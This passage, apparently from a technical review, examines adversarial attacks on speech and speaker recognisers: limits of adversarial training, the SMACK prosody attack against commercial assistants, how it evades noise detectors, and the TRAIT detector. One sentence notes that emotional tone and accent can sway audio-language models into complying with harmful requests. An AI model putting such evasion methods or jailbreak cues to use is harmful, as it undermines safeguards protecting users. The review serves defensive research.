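Under the first attack, compression appeared to improve accuracy by nearly 32 points. Tuning the attack better reduced this gain to 13.6 points. That figure comes from 1,000 recordings, so the true gain is roughly 9 to 18 points if the two results are treated as independent samples. This is still a real improvement, and the combined defence was also more accurate on clean speech. Chen and colleagues think the random compression acts like extra training data, because the model receives a slightly different version of each recording every time.

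The strongest attack needed 275 runs at each of its 100 steps, or 27,500 in total, compared with 100 for the model without compression. Chen and colleagues describe this as an increase of two orders of magnitude. The extra runs would matter most to an attacker who pays for each query. An attacker with a copy of the model can do the runs in parallel on their own hardware, so the defence would slow them down but not stop them. The defence also slows training, because the inner attack averaged over ten runs at each step.

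Other ways of processing the recording made adversarial training less effective. Smoothing the waveform or lowering its sampling rate reduced accuracy under 100-step PGD from 54% with adversarial training alone to 43–44%.

### Speaker verification and newer models

None of these studies tested adversarial training on speaker verification, which a bank would use. Lan and colleagues describe an earlier attempt to train a verification system with FGSM, which reduced its equal error rate only slightly. Verification may also be easier to attack than identification. Joshi and colleagues raised the equal error rate of an undefended verification system from 2.2% to 48.9%, close to guessing, with a cap of 0.0001. Their undefended identification model still had 83% accuracy at that cap, although the two tests used different recordings.

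Newer speaker models remain vulnerable without a defence. *An Effective Energy Mask-based Adversarial Evasion Attacks against Misclassification in Speaker Recognition* (2026) reports that PGD raised the equal error rate of ECAPA-TDNN, a widely used model, from 6.4% to 41.7%, and that of a larger residual network from 0.25% to 43.5%. In that paper, the attack is meant to stop systems from recognising people's voices without consent, so adversarially training such a system would weaken this protection.

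Several recent defences avoid retraining the speaker model. Bai and colleagues argue for cleaning the recordings instead, because adversarial training has to be repeated, with new adversarial examples, for every model a defender wants to protect. *MDD* (2025) describes a detector that flags suspicious recordings before they reach ECAPA-TDNN. *NCCR* (2025) also concerns detection, but still uses the 251 speakers and attack software of the earlier studies. The best-controlled results on adversarial training therefore come from small networks and a closed group of speakers, and it is uncertain how well they apply to current verification systems.

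### How far protection carries over to other additive attacks

Training at one cap gave little protection at a cap ten times larger. Changing the way the attack measures the perturbation can have a similar effect. A cap limits every sample separately. The $L_2$ norm instead limits the total energy of the perturbation:

$$\|\delta\|_2 = \sqrt{\sum_t \delta_t^2}$$

Jati and colleagues' PGD-trained model had an accuracy of 58% under the capped version of the Carlini-Wagner attack, but only 9% under the $L_2$ version. A perturbation can have a small $L_2$ norm and still exceed the cap of 0.002 used in training. Changing all 16,000 samples in a second of audio by 0.002 gives an $L_2$ norm of 0.25, and so does changing only 160 of them by 0.02, which is ten times the cap. They concluded that PGD training is not effective against the $L_2$ attack, probably because it had used only capped perturbations.

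Accuracy exaggerates the failure, because the $L_2$ attack has no fixed budget. It looks for the smallest perturbation that works, so with enough time it should nearly always find one. The size of that perturbation is more informative. Chen and colleagues also found 0% accuracy with and without PGD training, but the training lowered the average SNR of successful attacks from 56 dB to 37 dB, which means the perturbations had to be about nine times larger. They were still quieter than the perturbations used in training, which had an SNR of about 30 dB, so the protection carried over only in part.

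A defence can fail against a different attack algorithm even when the norm and the cap stay the same. The model that Pal and colleagues trained with feature scattering was right 96.5% of the time under a 40-step feature-scattering attack, but only 32.5% of the time under the Carlini-Wagner attack. PGD training protected much better against other capped attacks. In Chen and colleagues' tests, a PGD-trained model kept about 86% accuracy against two black-box attacks that had reduced the undefended model to below 1%. Both attacks are weaker than PGD, which probably explains much of this. Training against a strong attack seems to help against weaker attacks under the same cap, but training against a weak attack often fails to protect against stronger ones.

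Even that has an exception. In the experiments by Joshi and colleagues, training against PGD, the stronger attack, made the model more vulnerable to FGSM. Under FGSM at a cap of 0.01, the model without adversarial training kept 92% accuracy. This fell to 78% after PGD training at 0.001 and to 56% after PGD training at 0.01. The original model had been trained on loud background noise, echo and random noise, and a large single-step perturbation may affect it in much the same way as noise. Adversarial fine-tuning may have undone some of the benefit of that training.

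PGD training clearly helped against several attacks it had not included. Lan and colleagues are therefore too harsh on it when they rate adversarial training as having low generality, meaning that it resists only the attack used in training. But a defender cannot assume that protection will carry over to a new attack, even one that also adds noise to the waveform and differs only in the noise's norm or size, or in the algorithm that produces it.

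Chen and colleagues also tried Kenansville, an attack that does not add an optimised perturbation. It splits a recording into components and removes the weakest ones until the model makes a mistake. Under this attack, the PGD-trained model had an accuracy of 0.03%, the same as the undefended model. They attribute this to the difference between signal processing and optimisation. The size of the change may matter just as much. On another speaker model, Kenansville left an SNR of about 9 dB. For speech at an RMS level of 0.05, that means a typical change of 0.018 per sample, nine times the training cap. Adding Kenansville examples to the training did not help either, and it significantly reduced accuracy on clean speech. None of the four studies tested attacks on prosody, many of which change the timing of the words, as Kenansville does not.

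## What theory says about attacks outside the training budget

The simplest theoretical argument is that adversarial training gives no guarantee against changes to prosody. The training lowers the worst loss within the perturbation budget, and a change of pitch, rhythm or rate takes a recording outside that budget.

Tramèr and Boneh (2019), in *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, write that defences built for one type of perturbation typically offer no guarantees against others and sometimes make a model more vulnerable. A guarantee covers every change of a given type, so a model without one might still resist most of them, or none. The speaker models trained with projected gradient descent (PGD) were partly protected against attacks that limit the total energy of the change instead of the change to each sample. The argument is a reason not to assume protection,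 but it can't be used to predict how a particular model will do.

### How far a pitch change moves the waveform

Raising a pure tone by 1%, as in the earlier example, already takes it far outside a typical cap, and a larger rise shows how the difference builds up. Take a tone at 200 Hz with an amplitude of 0.1 and raise it to 210 Hz, a little less than a semitone. If both versions start together, the difference between them at time $t$ is

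$$0.1\sin(2\pi \cdot 210t) - 0.1\sin(2\pi \cdot 200t) = 0.2\,\sin(2\pi \cdot 5t)\,\cos(2\pi \cdot 205t)$$

The cosine oscillates quickly, and the slower sine that multiplies it sets the amplitude. After 50 milliseconds the two tones are in opposite phase and differ by up to 0.2, which is 100 times a cap of 0.002.

Averaged over time, the difference has twice the power of the original tone, which gives a signal-to-noise ratio (SNR) of about -3 dB. Nafez and colleagues tested their recognisers with noise at an SNR of 27 dB or more, so the difference caused by this pitch change has about 1,000 times the power of the loudest noise they allowed.

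The pitch could rise by only about 0.003 Hz, or 0.0016%, and stay within the cap for one second. Lining up the two tones in the middle of that second instead of at the start would double the allowed rise, but no listener would notice either change.

The mismatch is smaller for loudness, which is also part of prosody. Turning the same tone up by 2% just reaches the cap, while turning it up by 1 dB changes some samples by 0.012, six times the cap. Almost any audible change of prosody therefore exceeds a typical noise budget, though by very different amounts.

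Images have the same problem. Engstrom, Tran and colleagues (2017) point out in *Exploring the Landscape of Spatial Robustness* that two pictures look alike if their pixel values are close enough, but so do a picture and a slightly rotated copy, even though many of their pixels differ a lot. A budget can also limit changes to something other than the waveform. Liao and colleagues limit the change to a recording's internal speech features to 10% of the features' overall size and set no limit on changes to the waveform samples.

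### Small changes and large ones

Adversarial training should give some protection against very small changes of any type. *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension* (Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues, 2018) shows that when the budget is small enough, adversarial training amounts to the penalty on steep loss gradients described earlier for speech recognisers.

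A smaller gradient also limits what a tiny pitch change can do. Let $a(x,s)$ be recording $x$ with its pitch raised by $s$ Hz, and let $v$ be the rate at which the waveform changes as $s$ rises from zero. For very small $s$,

$$L(a(x,s)) - L(x) \approx s\,\langle \nabla_x L, v\rangle \leq s\,\|\nabla_x L\|_1\,\|v\|_\infty$$

For the 200 Hz tone, the largest entry of $v$ over one second is about 0.63 per Hz. A shift of 0.003 Hz therefore changes the waveform by about 0.002, as before. For a shift of 10 Hz, the same approximation gives a change of 6.3, but the two tones can never differ by more than 0.2. The approximation therefore fails for the waveform itself, and the curvature of the model's loss can add further error.

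An exact expression for a smooth loss adds up the effects of the whole change in pitch, from zero to $S$ Hz:

$$L(a(x,S)) - L(x) = \int_0^S \Big\langle \nabla_x L(a(x,s)),\, \frac{\partial a}{\partial s}\Big\rangle \, ds$$

Training flattens the loss near $s=0$, but the integral also depends on the gradient at 203 Hz, 207 Hz and every pitch in between. If the training data include similar speech at those pitches, training may flatten the loss there too, but I would not rely on this. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues found a large difference between gradient sizes on training images and on new ones, and suggest that outside the training set a network's gradients may move back towards the steep ones it had before training.

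Azizmalayeri and Rohban (2021), in *Lagrangian Objective Function Leads to Improved Unforeseen Attack Generalization in Adversarial Training*, try to control how fast the loss rises outside the budget. Their inner attack maximises the loss minus $\lambda$ times the perturbation's $L_2$ norm, with no fixed cap on the perturbation's size. They argue that the worst-case loss then rises at a rate of about $\lambda$ as the perturbation grows, so an attack slightly larger than the training attack should do only slightly more damage.

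The argument holds only for small differences in size. At 16,000 samples a second, the 10 Hz shift has an $L_2$ norm of about 12.6 over one second, compared with at most 0.25 for noise capped at 0.002. Much smaller mismatches can also weaken protection. *Towards One-for-All Robustness Across a Continuum of Threat Levels* (2026) reports that robustness learned at one budget generalises poorly to others, even when the type of noise stays the same.

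### When robustness would carry over

Dai, Mahloujifar and Mittal (2022), in *Formulating Robustness Against Unforeseen Attacks*, give a formal definition of the problem. They describe an attack by the set $N(x)$ of inputs it can produce from $x$, and measure a model $f$ by its average worst loss $\ell$ over that set:

$$L_N(f) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)} \max_{x' \in N(x)} \ell(f(x'), y)$$

The developer trains against a source set $S$, and the attacker uses a target set $T$. If $S$ contains everything in $T$, the developer has foreseen the attack and $L_T$ cannot exceed $L_S$. If $T$ contains all of $S$ and more, the attack is unforeseen and $L_T$ is at least as large as $L_S$, and the question is how much larger.

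For speech, $S$ might contain every version of a recording with noise capped at 0.002, while $T$ contains those versions plus ones with the pitch raised or lowered by up to 5%. An attacker who can only change the pitch does not fit the definition exactly, but can do no more damage than one who can choose between pitch and noise.

To limit the gap, Dai and colleagues split the model into a feature extractor $h$ and a final classifier. They define the variation of $h$ as the average, over recordings, of the largest distance between the features of any two inputs in the set:

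$$V(h,N) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)} \max_{x_1,x_2 \in N(x)} \|h(x_1)-h(x_2)\|_2$$

They then prove that

$$L_T(f) - L_S(f) \leq \rho\,\sigma\,V(h,T)$$

Here $\sigma$ limits how much the classifier can magnify a difference in features, and $\rho$ limits how much the loss can magnify a difference in the classifier's output. The result holds because the worst inputs in $S$ and in $T$ both belong to $T$, so their features can be no further apart than the largest distance within $T$.

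If changes of pitch hardly move the features, then, robustness to noise carries over. The catch is that $V(h,T)$ depends on the pitch changes missing from training. To predict it from noise alone, Dai and colleagues need what they call an expansion function $s$, which rises from $s(0)=0$ and satisfies

$$V(h,T) \leq s\big(V(h,S)\big)$$

for every feature extractor the model could learn. Making the features less sensitive to noise would then also lower the limit on their sensitivity to pitch.

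Such a function provably exists between common noise budgets if the features are a linear function of the input and the extractor meets a mild condition. Even then, the limit can be too loose to help. The 10 Hz shift has about 50 times the $L_2$ norm of the largest capped noise. If noise up to the capped size can move a linear extractor's features by at most 1, the limit for the pitch shift is about 50.

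For neural networks, they say it is unclear whether an expansion function exists even between noise budgets. No expansion function exists from noise to pitch changes if the network is unrestricted, because a flexible enough network could keep its features constant for all faintly noisy versions of a recording and change them abruptly when the pitch rises. Its variation would be zero under noise and large under pitch changes, so a guarantee would need some restriction on what the network can learn.

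For 315 versions of image networks saved during adversarial training, Dai and colleagues also plotted variation in the training set against variation under other attacks, including StAdv, which bends an image by moving its pixels slightly. In each case they could draw a straight line above all the points, and used its slope to predict losses.

For one network trained on capped noise, the predicted loss under StAdv was 9.87 and the measured loss was 5.13. For a network trained with an added penalty on variation, the predicted loss was 3.05 and the measured loss was 2.11. Both predictions are far above the measured losses, as one might expect from an upper limit. But in two of the twelve comparisons, the measured loss was higher than the prediction. In the worse case, it was 1.51 against a prediction of 1.16. Measured losses can't exceed a true upper limit, so the fitted lines are only estimates.

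A tighter version of the bound compares each input $u$ in $T$ with the input $w$ in $S$ that has the most similar features:

$$L_T(f) - L_S(f) \leq \rho\,\sigma\;\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)} \; \max_{u \in T(x)} \; \min_{w \in S(x)} \; \|h(u)-h(w)\|_2$$

Robustness to faint noise carries over to pitch changes if, for every pitch change the attacker can make, some faintly noisy version of the original recording gives the model nearly the same features. The two waveforms can be very different as long as the features are similar.

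*Adapting to Evolving Adversaries with Regularized Continual Robust Training* (Dai, Cianfarani and colleagues, 2025) removes the requirement that one attack include the other. Its limit on the gap adds together how far each attack can move the model's outputs, plus an allowance for testing only a sample of inputs. Training on noise can reduce the noise part, but a developer would still have to measure how far pitch changes move the outputs.

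### When resisting noise makes a model more vulnerable

Protection against noise can conflict with protection against other changes. Tramèr and Boneh prove this for an artificial task with two classes. Each input has one strong feature that usually reveals the class and many weak features that are each only slightly informative about it. Faint noise can reverse the weak features but not the strong one, so a classifier that resists noise has to rely on the strong feature.

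A second attacker can move the strong feature to any of $N$ positions, much as shifting a picture moves an object. A classifier can resist this by ignoring all $N$ positions, but then it has only weak features left, which noise can reverse. For any classifier, the average of its error rates under the two attacks is at least

$$\frac{1}{2} - O\!\left(\frac{1}{\sqrt{N}}\right)$$

When $N$ is large, this is close to guessing.

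A speech recogniser could face a similar conflict if it relied on a strong cue at a particular frequency or moment, since changing the pitch or rhythm would move that cue. The proof shows that noise training could backfire, but it doesn't establish that this happens with speech. Tramèr and Boneh stress that their data are much simpler than real data, and speech usually offers several cues to the same word.

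They also prove that, for some linear classifiers on this task, an attacker who combines a little noise with a small movement causes more errors than one who picks the more effective of the two for each input. A recogniser that resists noise and pitch changes when each is used alone might likewise fail when an attacker combines them.

### Why waveform distance does not settle the matter

A change to a recording can far exceed the noise budget and still leave the speech easy to recognise. Delaying the 200 Hz tone by one sample, a sixteen-thousandth of a second, changes some samples by nearly 0.008, about four times the cap. Nobody would hear the delay, and a usable recogniser has to work even when someone starts speaking slightly later.

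Recognisers also handle much larger changes without any adversarial training. *Speech Robust Bench* (Shah, Solans and colleagues, 2024) tested many recognisers on a group of special effects that includes changes to pitch, speed, tempo, bass and chorus. It reports the rise in word error rate (WER), adjusted for how much each effect reduced speech quality. The attack in the last column is PGD, made separately for each recording and model at SNRs from 10 to 40 dB.

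| Recogniser | WER on clean speech | Adjusted rise under special effects | Rise under PGD, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whisper large | 8.0% | 2.8 | 53.6 |
| Canary | 6.0% | 15.0 | 61.7 |
| wav2vec2 large | 9.7% | 24.1 | 31.1 |

Whisper was the most robust to the effects, while Canary was unusually sensitive to changes in speed and pitch despite making fewer errors on clean speech. The wav2vec2 model did worst under the effects but best under PGD. Robustness to adversarial noise therefore seems at least partly separate from robustness to changes in how speech sounds.

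This tolerance has limits. In a test from *PAREDA* (2026), a data set of research discussions in several accents, playing speech at 1.5 times normal speed raised the WER of OpenAI's Whisper service from about 18% to 26% on Australian speakers and from 10% to 15% on Indian speakers. But *There is more than one kind of robustness* (2022) reports that PGD noise with a ten-thousandth of the speech's power raised the WER of Whisper models by 35 to 89 points. Such noise changes the waveform far less than the faster playback does, but it raised WER much more.

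These figures describe ordinary changes, whereas an attacker looks for the worst one. Whisper handled random white noise considerably better than a similar model trained on less speech, but its training did not make it more resistant to untargeted PGD attacks. A recogniser might likewise transcribe most higher-pitched recordings correctly and still fail at a particular combination of pitch and timing.

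Only experiments can show whether adversarial training on noise makes such failures rarer, and how thorough they can be depends on how much the attacker may change. Engstrom and colleagues could try all 775 combinations of rotation and position on their grid for each image. A single pitch setting for a whole sentence would be just as easy to check. But if each of ten syllables can take any of five pitches and five durations, the sentence has about 95 trillion versions. A tester can search only a tiny fraction of them, so the worst failure found is a lower bound on what an attacker could achieve.

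## Attacks that change prosody

SMACK, which Yu and colleagues published in 2023, is the main study of an attribute-level attack on speech. The attacker searches for a way to say a sentence so that a recogniser outputs a different sentence, or a speaker system mistakes one person for another. The attack requires only black-box access to the target and adds no noise signal to the recording.

### What the attacker changes

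SMACK uses a speech generator $G$, a neural network that makes a new recording from three inputs:

$$x' = G(w, x, p)$$

Here $w$ is the text of the sentence, $x$ is the original recording, and $p$ is the prosody vector, a list of numbers that controls how the generator delivers the sentence from moment to moment. The attacker changes only $p$. The text is meant to keep the words the same, and a summary of the speaker's voice, which the generator extracts from $x$, is meant to keep the voice the same. However, an unusual prosody vector could still make the generator blur a consonant or shift the voice.

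The search weighs progress towards the attacker's goal against an automatic score for how natural each version sounds, with no limit on how far $x'$ may be from $x$. This is looser than a perturbation budget, because the search can choose a version that sounds worse if it comes closer to the goal.

Yu and colleagues describe the numbers in the prosody vector as uninterpretable. Nobody can tell from a successful vector whether the pitch rose by 10% or one syllable became longer, so their results do not show which part of prosody the systems are sensitive to.

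### How often it worked

Yu and colleagues attacked recognisers using 500 sentences from Common Voice, a public collection of recordings. They made five target phrases for each sentence by replacing some or all of its words, and counted an attack as successful only if the recogniser output the target phrase exactly.

| Recogniser | Successful attacks | Average number of queries |
|---|---|---|
| CMU Sphinx | 79.7% | 1,386 |
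| DeepSpeech 2 | 88.3% | 1,275 |
| Google | 81.8% | 1,149 |
| iFlytek | 90.6% | 908 |
| Microsoft Azure | 84.2% | 1,067 |

The prosody attack by Yu and colleagues had a mean success rate of 84.9%. On 100 of the same sentence-target pairs, a black-box attack that adds noise needed an average of 9,620 queries, about eight times as many as the prosody attack. Yu and colleagues think their search was faster because it measures how similar two phrases are in sound as well as spelling. A noise attack could use the same measure, so the difference in queries may have little to do with prosody.

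Success depended on the target phrase. For six malicious commands, it ranged from 73.3% for a request to transfer a thousand dollars to 100% for "open the door". Attacks generally worked better when the target shared more sounds with the original, particularly stressed ones, though a recogniser also transcribed "like who" as "what's wrong". Yu and colleagues list this dependence on similar sounds as a key limitation. An attacker who can change only the delivery is mostly limited to targets that the original could be misheard as.

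SMACK recordings also worked more often than noise attacks when played aloud. With a loudspeaker 50 cm from a phone, 56.8% still worked, compared with 23.6% and 33.7% for two noise attacks. At two metres, SMACK's success rate fell to 30.4%. A room distorts the fine detail that noise attacks rely on much more than it distorts the rhythm of a sentence.

The attack's mean success rate was 99.2% against two speaker systems, each with five enrolled people. The rate was the same whether or not the attacker and the target were the same gender. In the two failures, the system still accepted the recording as an enrolled speaker other than the target.

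Both speaker systems are of older types, GMM-UBM and i-vector, which describe a voice by the statistics of its acoustic features. The speaker models that researchers have trained adversarially are neural networks trained end to end, and an experiment with additive noise suggests that results on the older types may not carry over to them. Wang, Yan and colleagues (2023), in *A Practical Survey on Emerging Threats from AI-driven Voice Attacks*, made ten adversarial examples on each of the two older types. All 20 fooled the models they were made on, but none fooled the neural model ECAPA-TDNN when played through a loudspeaker. Playback may account for some of that failure. The experiment also did not cover attacks that query the neural model directly, as SMACK does with its targets, and neither study tried SMACK on such a model.

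### What listeners heard

Yu and colleagues tested whether people still heard the original words by asking 168 listeners to transcribe recordings and rate their quality from 1 to 5. The noise attack is Carlini and Wagner's.

| Recordings | Listeners' word error rate (WER) | Quality rating |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 2.15% | 3.77 |
| SMACK | 4.68% | 3.58 |
| Noise attack | 18.8% | 1.89 |

Listeners made about twice as many errors on SMACK recordings as on the originals, but still got more than 95% of the words right. The test used only four recordings of each kind, so the figures depend heavily on which recordings Yu and colleagues picked, however many people listened.

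An average over all the words can also hide the errors that matter most. Suppose an attack makes a recogniser get one word wrong in a ten-word sentence, and half the listeners mishear only that word. The listeners' average WER would be only 5%, even though the attacked word was ambiguous to people too. Yu and colleagues do not report whether listeners misheard the same words that the recognisers got wrong.

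In the test for attacks on speaker systems, listeners compared each SMACK recording with a genuine recording of the person the attacker was imitating. They were wrong or unsure 7.8% of the time, against 4.6% for ordinary recordings of two different people, so SMACK recordings rarely sound like their target to listeners. But the listeners never compared SMACK recordings with the original speaker, so the study does not directly test whether people would still recognise that speaker's voice.

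### Prosody or the generator?

Every SMACK recording is synthetic, but the originals it is compared with are real. To separate the effect of prosody from that of synthesis, one would pass each original recording through the generator with its prosody unchanged and test the target system on the output. Yu and colleagues report no such control.

Synthesis alone could hardly make a recogniser output the attacker's chosen sentence 85% of the time, because distortion unrelated to the target would produce random errors. But the search could exploit the generator's flaws. If some prosody vectors make the generator slur a word in a way that brings it closer to the target, the search will favour those vectors. The attack would then succeed partly because of unclear speech that no person would produce.

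The speaker results may partly reflect the choice of recordings rather than the changes to prosody. Yu and colleagues trained the generator on LibriSpeech, a collection of audiobook recordings, and took the five enrolled speakers from the same collection, while the attackers' voices came from TIMIT. Passing a TIMIT voice through the generator may make it sound more like a LibriSpeech recording even if its prosody is unchanged. Yu and colleagues also do not mention excluding the enrolled speakers' recordings from the training data, so the generator may have learned from them. A control with unchanged prosody would show how much of the 99.2% comes from the generator's training data.

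A later attack comes closer to having such a control. In *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Automatic Speech Recognition Systems*, Jin, Shen and colleagues (2024) used a generator that represents the content, pitch, rhythm and timbre of a recording as separate codes. They gave each recording another person's pitch and rhythm, then used white-box access to adjust those two codes until DeepSpeech 2 output a target sentence. On 100 recordings, the attack succeeded 82% of the time when it adjusted both codes, 76% with rhythm alone and 8% with pitch alone.

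Listeners rated the original recordings at 4.35 out of 5. Changing the style without an attack lowered the rating to 3.50, and with the attack it averaged 3.68, so the generator apparently caused all of the loss in quality. Jin and colleagues do not report how well DeepSpeech 2 transcribed the restyled speech before the attack, so there is no equivalent control for the recogniser.

The gap between rhythm and pitch may overstate how much recognisers depend on timing, because the rhythm code also seems to carry some information about the words themselves, so adjusting it may change more than timing. When Jin and colleagues replaced the rhythm code with random values, listeners could no longer make out the words. Doing the same to the pitch code changed how the speech sounded but left it intelligible. The study's listeners rated quality but did not transcribe anything, so it is unclear in how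 many of the successful recordings a person would still hear the original sentence.

Jin and colleagues also tested style changes combined with additive noise. Noise alone succeeded 61% of the time, and noise added after changing pitch and rhythm succeeded 85% of the time. This fits the theoretical worry that a model may be more vulnerable to combined changes than to either one alone, although listeners rated the combined recordings about as poorly as those with noise alone.

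### Why detectors for noise miss it

Yu and colleagues tested SMACK against a detector by Yang and colleagues. According to the survey *Safety in Embodied AI* (2026), the detector compares transcripts of parts of a recording with the transcript of the whole. For ordinary speech, the transcripts match. Attackers usually tune additive noise to work on a complete recording, so cutting the recording tends to break the attack and make the transcripts differ.

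The detector's AUC is the probability that it gives a randomly chosen adversarial example a more suspicious score than a randomly chosen original. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect detection gives 1. The AUC was 0.92 on 100 noise attacks and 0.534 on 100 SMACK recordings with the same originals and target phrases. The margin of error on the lower figure is about 0.08, so the detector may have done no better than chance on the SMACK recordings.

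One likely reason is that SMACK works best when the target sounds like the original throughout. If a recogniser makes the same errors on each part of the sentence as on the whole, the transcripts will agree. But evading this detector does not seem to be unique to prosody attacks. *Zero-Query Adversarial Attack on Black-box Automatic Speech Recognition Systems* (2024) describes adversarial examples built to fool many surrogate recognisers at once, and all of these examples got past the same kind of check.

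SMACK also got past a detector of synthetic voices, which classified 113 of 120 recordings as genuine. The generator may leave few artefacts, or it may leave artefacts that the detector was not built to detect. Yu and colleagues note that such detectors often work only for the kinds of synthesis they were designed for.

Wang and colleagues found a similar weakness in WaveGuard, which processes a recording and checks whether the transcript changes. When WaveGuard lowered and then restored the sampling rate, it detected six to ten of the ten recordings from each noise attack they tried, but only three of ten SMACK recordings. It detected one SMACK recording by rebuilding the audio from its spectrogram, and none with two other kinds of processing. These methods remove faint detail but do not undo larger changes such as a stretched syllable.

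Wang and colleagues got a very different result with Void, which is meant to tell live speech from sound played through a loudspeaker. It let through only 20% of SMACK recordings, but also only 26% of ordinary recordings played through a loudspeaker, so it was probably reacting to the loudspeaker and not to the prosody. Detecting loudspeakers would still stop an attacker who has to play a recording to a device in someone's home, but not one who sends a file to an online service. Void also rejected 23% of live human speech, which would be hard to accept in a product.

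### Commercial systems

Wang and colleagues tested ten SMACK recordings, made to attack Google's speech-to-text service, on eight commercial systems. They sent the recordings as files to three online services and played them through a loudspeaker to five voice assistants. For comparison, the last column gives their results for Devil's Whisper, an attack that hides commands in music.

| System | How it received the audio | SMACK | Devil's Whisper |
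|---|---|---|---|
| Google speech-to-text | file | 8/10 | 10/10 |
| Microsoft Azure | file | 1/10 | 10/10 |
| Amazon AWS | file | 0/10 | 2/10 |
| Google Home | loudspeaker | 4/10 | 0/10 |
| Apple Siri | loudspeaker | 3/10 | 0/10 |
| Microsoft Cortana | loudspeaker | 1/10 | 0/10 |
| Amazon Echo | loudspeaker | 0/10 | 0/10 |
| Samsung Bixby | loudspeaker | 0/10 | 0/10 |

Of the four attacks on recognisers in this comparison, only SMACK ever worked through a loudspeaker. It did about as well on Google's service as Yu and colleagues had reported, but transferred poorly to other services. The contrast is clearest for Azure, where the success rate was 84.2% when Yu and colleagues attacked the service directly and one in ten with recordings made for Google. An attacker therefore seems to need many queries to the target system, and providers can make these harder to get by limiting how often a customer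 can send near-identical requests. Siri and Bixby have no open interface for such queries.

With zero successes in only ten recordings, the true success rate could still be as high as about 25%.

Some attacks failed against Bixby because it corrected its transcription. In one case, it first transcribed "typhoon is coming" as "an iPhone is coming", then changed this to the more sensible original phrase. A recogniser that favours plausible sentences can undo some of these errors without any defence against attacks. This would help less if the attacker chose a target as plausible as the original.

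The risk extends beyond transcription. *Audio Jailbreaks in Large Audio-Language Models* reviews evidence that a speaker's emotional tone and accent can affect whether audio-language models comply with harmful requests.

### A detector that catches most SMACK recordings

*From Pixels to Trajectory* (Gao, Peng and colleagues, 2025) describes TRAIT, a detector that makes no assumption about how an attacker alters the input. It relies on checkpoints that a developer can save after each pass through the training data. TRAIT runs each recording through the final model and all the checkpoints. The correct transcript is unknown, so TRAIT treats the final model's output as correct and computes each checkpoint's loss against it. These losses form a curve that shows how the model's transcription of the recording developed during training.

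For ordinary speech, these curves usually have a typical shape. For an adversarial example, the earlier versions were less likely to give the final model's output, so the curve looks different. The difference is often subtle, so TRAIT compresses the curve to remove noise and then converts it into frequencies. A classifier trained only on ordinary inputs then flags anything unusual.

Gao and colleagues trained DeepSpeech 2 for 70 epochs, saved all 70 versions and attacked the last one with SMACK, using 500 Common Voice recordings. The attack succeeded 87.6% of the time. The detector TRAIT caught 95.7% of the successful attacks when set to reject 1% of ordinary inputs, and 96.8% when set to reject 5%. At the 1% setting, an attacker who did not know about the detector would get a wrong transcript past it in fewer than 4% of attempts.

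This is strong evidence that prosody attacks do not generally evade defences. Yu and colleagues say in their abstract that SMACK can evade state-of-the-art defences, but they tested two detectors, neither designed for altered prosody. The narrower conclusion that methods which look for traces of noise tend to miss SMACK is well supported.

The detection rate may not carry over to real use. If one request in 1,000 is an attack, a false rejection rate of 1% means TRAIT would raise about ten false alarms for every real one. The SMACK test has a gap like the one in the original study. Gao and colleagues do not say whether they set the rejection rate using Common Voice recordings, and they report no test on speech that had gone through the generator with its prosody unchanged. TRAIT might therefore have flagged some recordings because they were synthetic, or because they came from a collection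 other than LibriSpeech, which DeepSpeech 2 was trained on.

An attacker who knows about TRAIT might also evade it more often. Gao and colleagues tested attackers who tried to imitate the curve of an ordinary input, and TRAIT still caught more than 95% of the successful attempts, but they tested this only on images with a single-step noise attack. Someone using SMACK could add TRAIT's output to the search and look for a delivery that fools both the recogniser and the detector.

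TRAIT requires access that many defenders lack. A company that trains its own recogniser can easily save the checkpoints. Someone who downloads a public model usually receives only the final version, and a customer of an online service doesn't receive the model at all. Checkpoints from fine-tuning might be enough. Gao and colleagues used only ten of them to get detection rates above 98% on a text model, but did not try this with speech. The defender also has to run every recording through all the checkpoints. Running them in parallel keeps the delay short but doesn't reduce the computation. Using fewer checkpoints would reduce it, and in tests on images, the first ten did nearly as well as the full set.

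### Evading a detector is not defeating adversarial training

A detector flags suspect recordings, while adversarial training changes the recogniser's output, so an attack can get past one defence and fail against the other. For example, if SMACK exploited a fragile cue, training on noise might make a recogniser rely less on that cue. The recogniser would then transcribe "typhoon" correctly, even though no noise detector would flag the altered recording. Conversely, TRAIT could flag a recording that an adversarially trained recogniser gets wrong.

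The AUC of 0.534 and the success rates therefore do not show whether adversarial training protects against changes of prosody. Yu et al., Jin et al., Wang et al. and Gao et al. did not compare an adversarially trained model with an ordinary one. Outsiders do not know how the companies trained the commercial systems. Even if Google had used adversarial training, nobody could tell whether it had helped without comparing the 81.8% with a result for an undefended version of the same model.

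Yu and colleagues name adversarial training as a possible defence, but they mean training on examples generated by SMACK, which took about eight minutes each. Jin and colleagues suggest converting all speech to one fixed style before recognition. Neither group tested its suggestion. The conversion would require another generator, and any errors it made would be passed on to the recogniser.

A direct test would train one of two copies of a recogniser on additive noise, then run SMACK afresh on each copy with the same number of queries. Reusing recordings made on the ordinary copy would not be enough, because they might fail on the noise-trained copy merely through poor transfer. With 500 recordings for each copy, a difference of about five percentage points in the success rate would be distinguishable from chance. Liao and colleagues' experiments with altered speech features come closer to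 such a test.

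## Adversarially trained audio models tested outside their training budget

Liao and colleagues attacked four adversarially trained versions of Whisper-small with speech rebuilt from altered features. Their test is the most direct evidence available on whether training against additive noise protects a recogniser against a different kind of change. The attack did almost as much damage to the trained versions as to the ordinary model.

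### How the attack rebuilds speech

The attack uses two networks that stay fixed throughout. An encoder $E$, called WavLM-Large, turns a recording into learned features that describe each short frame of speech. A vocoder $V$ turns features back into a waveform. The attacker changes the features in between:

$$x' = V(E(x)+\delta), \qquad \frac{\|\delta\|_F}{\|E(x)\|_F} \leq 0.1$$

The norm $\|\cdot\|_F$ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries, so the change can be at most a tenth of the features' overall size.

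The attack adjusts $\delta$ over 50 steps to make an undefended copy of Whisper-small assign a lower probability to the correct transcript. A second term in the loss penalizes abrupt changes in features between frames and excessive energy above 6,000 Hz, since listeners could hear either as distortion.

To check whether rebuilding speech with a vocoder causes errors by itself, Liao and colleagues ran the same procedure without the attack objective. The word error rate (WER) was 6.6%, compared with 4.75% for the original recordings and 75.4% with the attack. The vocoder therefore accounts for about 2 points of the 71-point rise.

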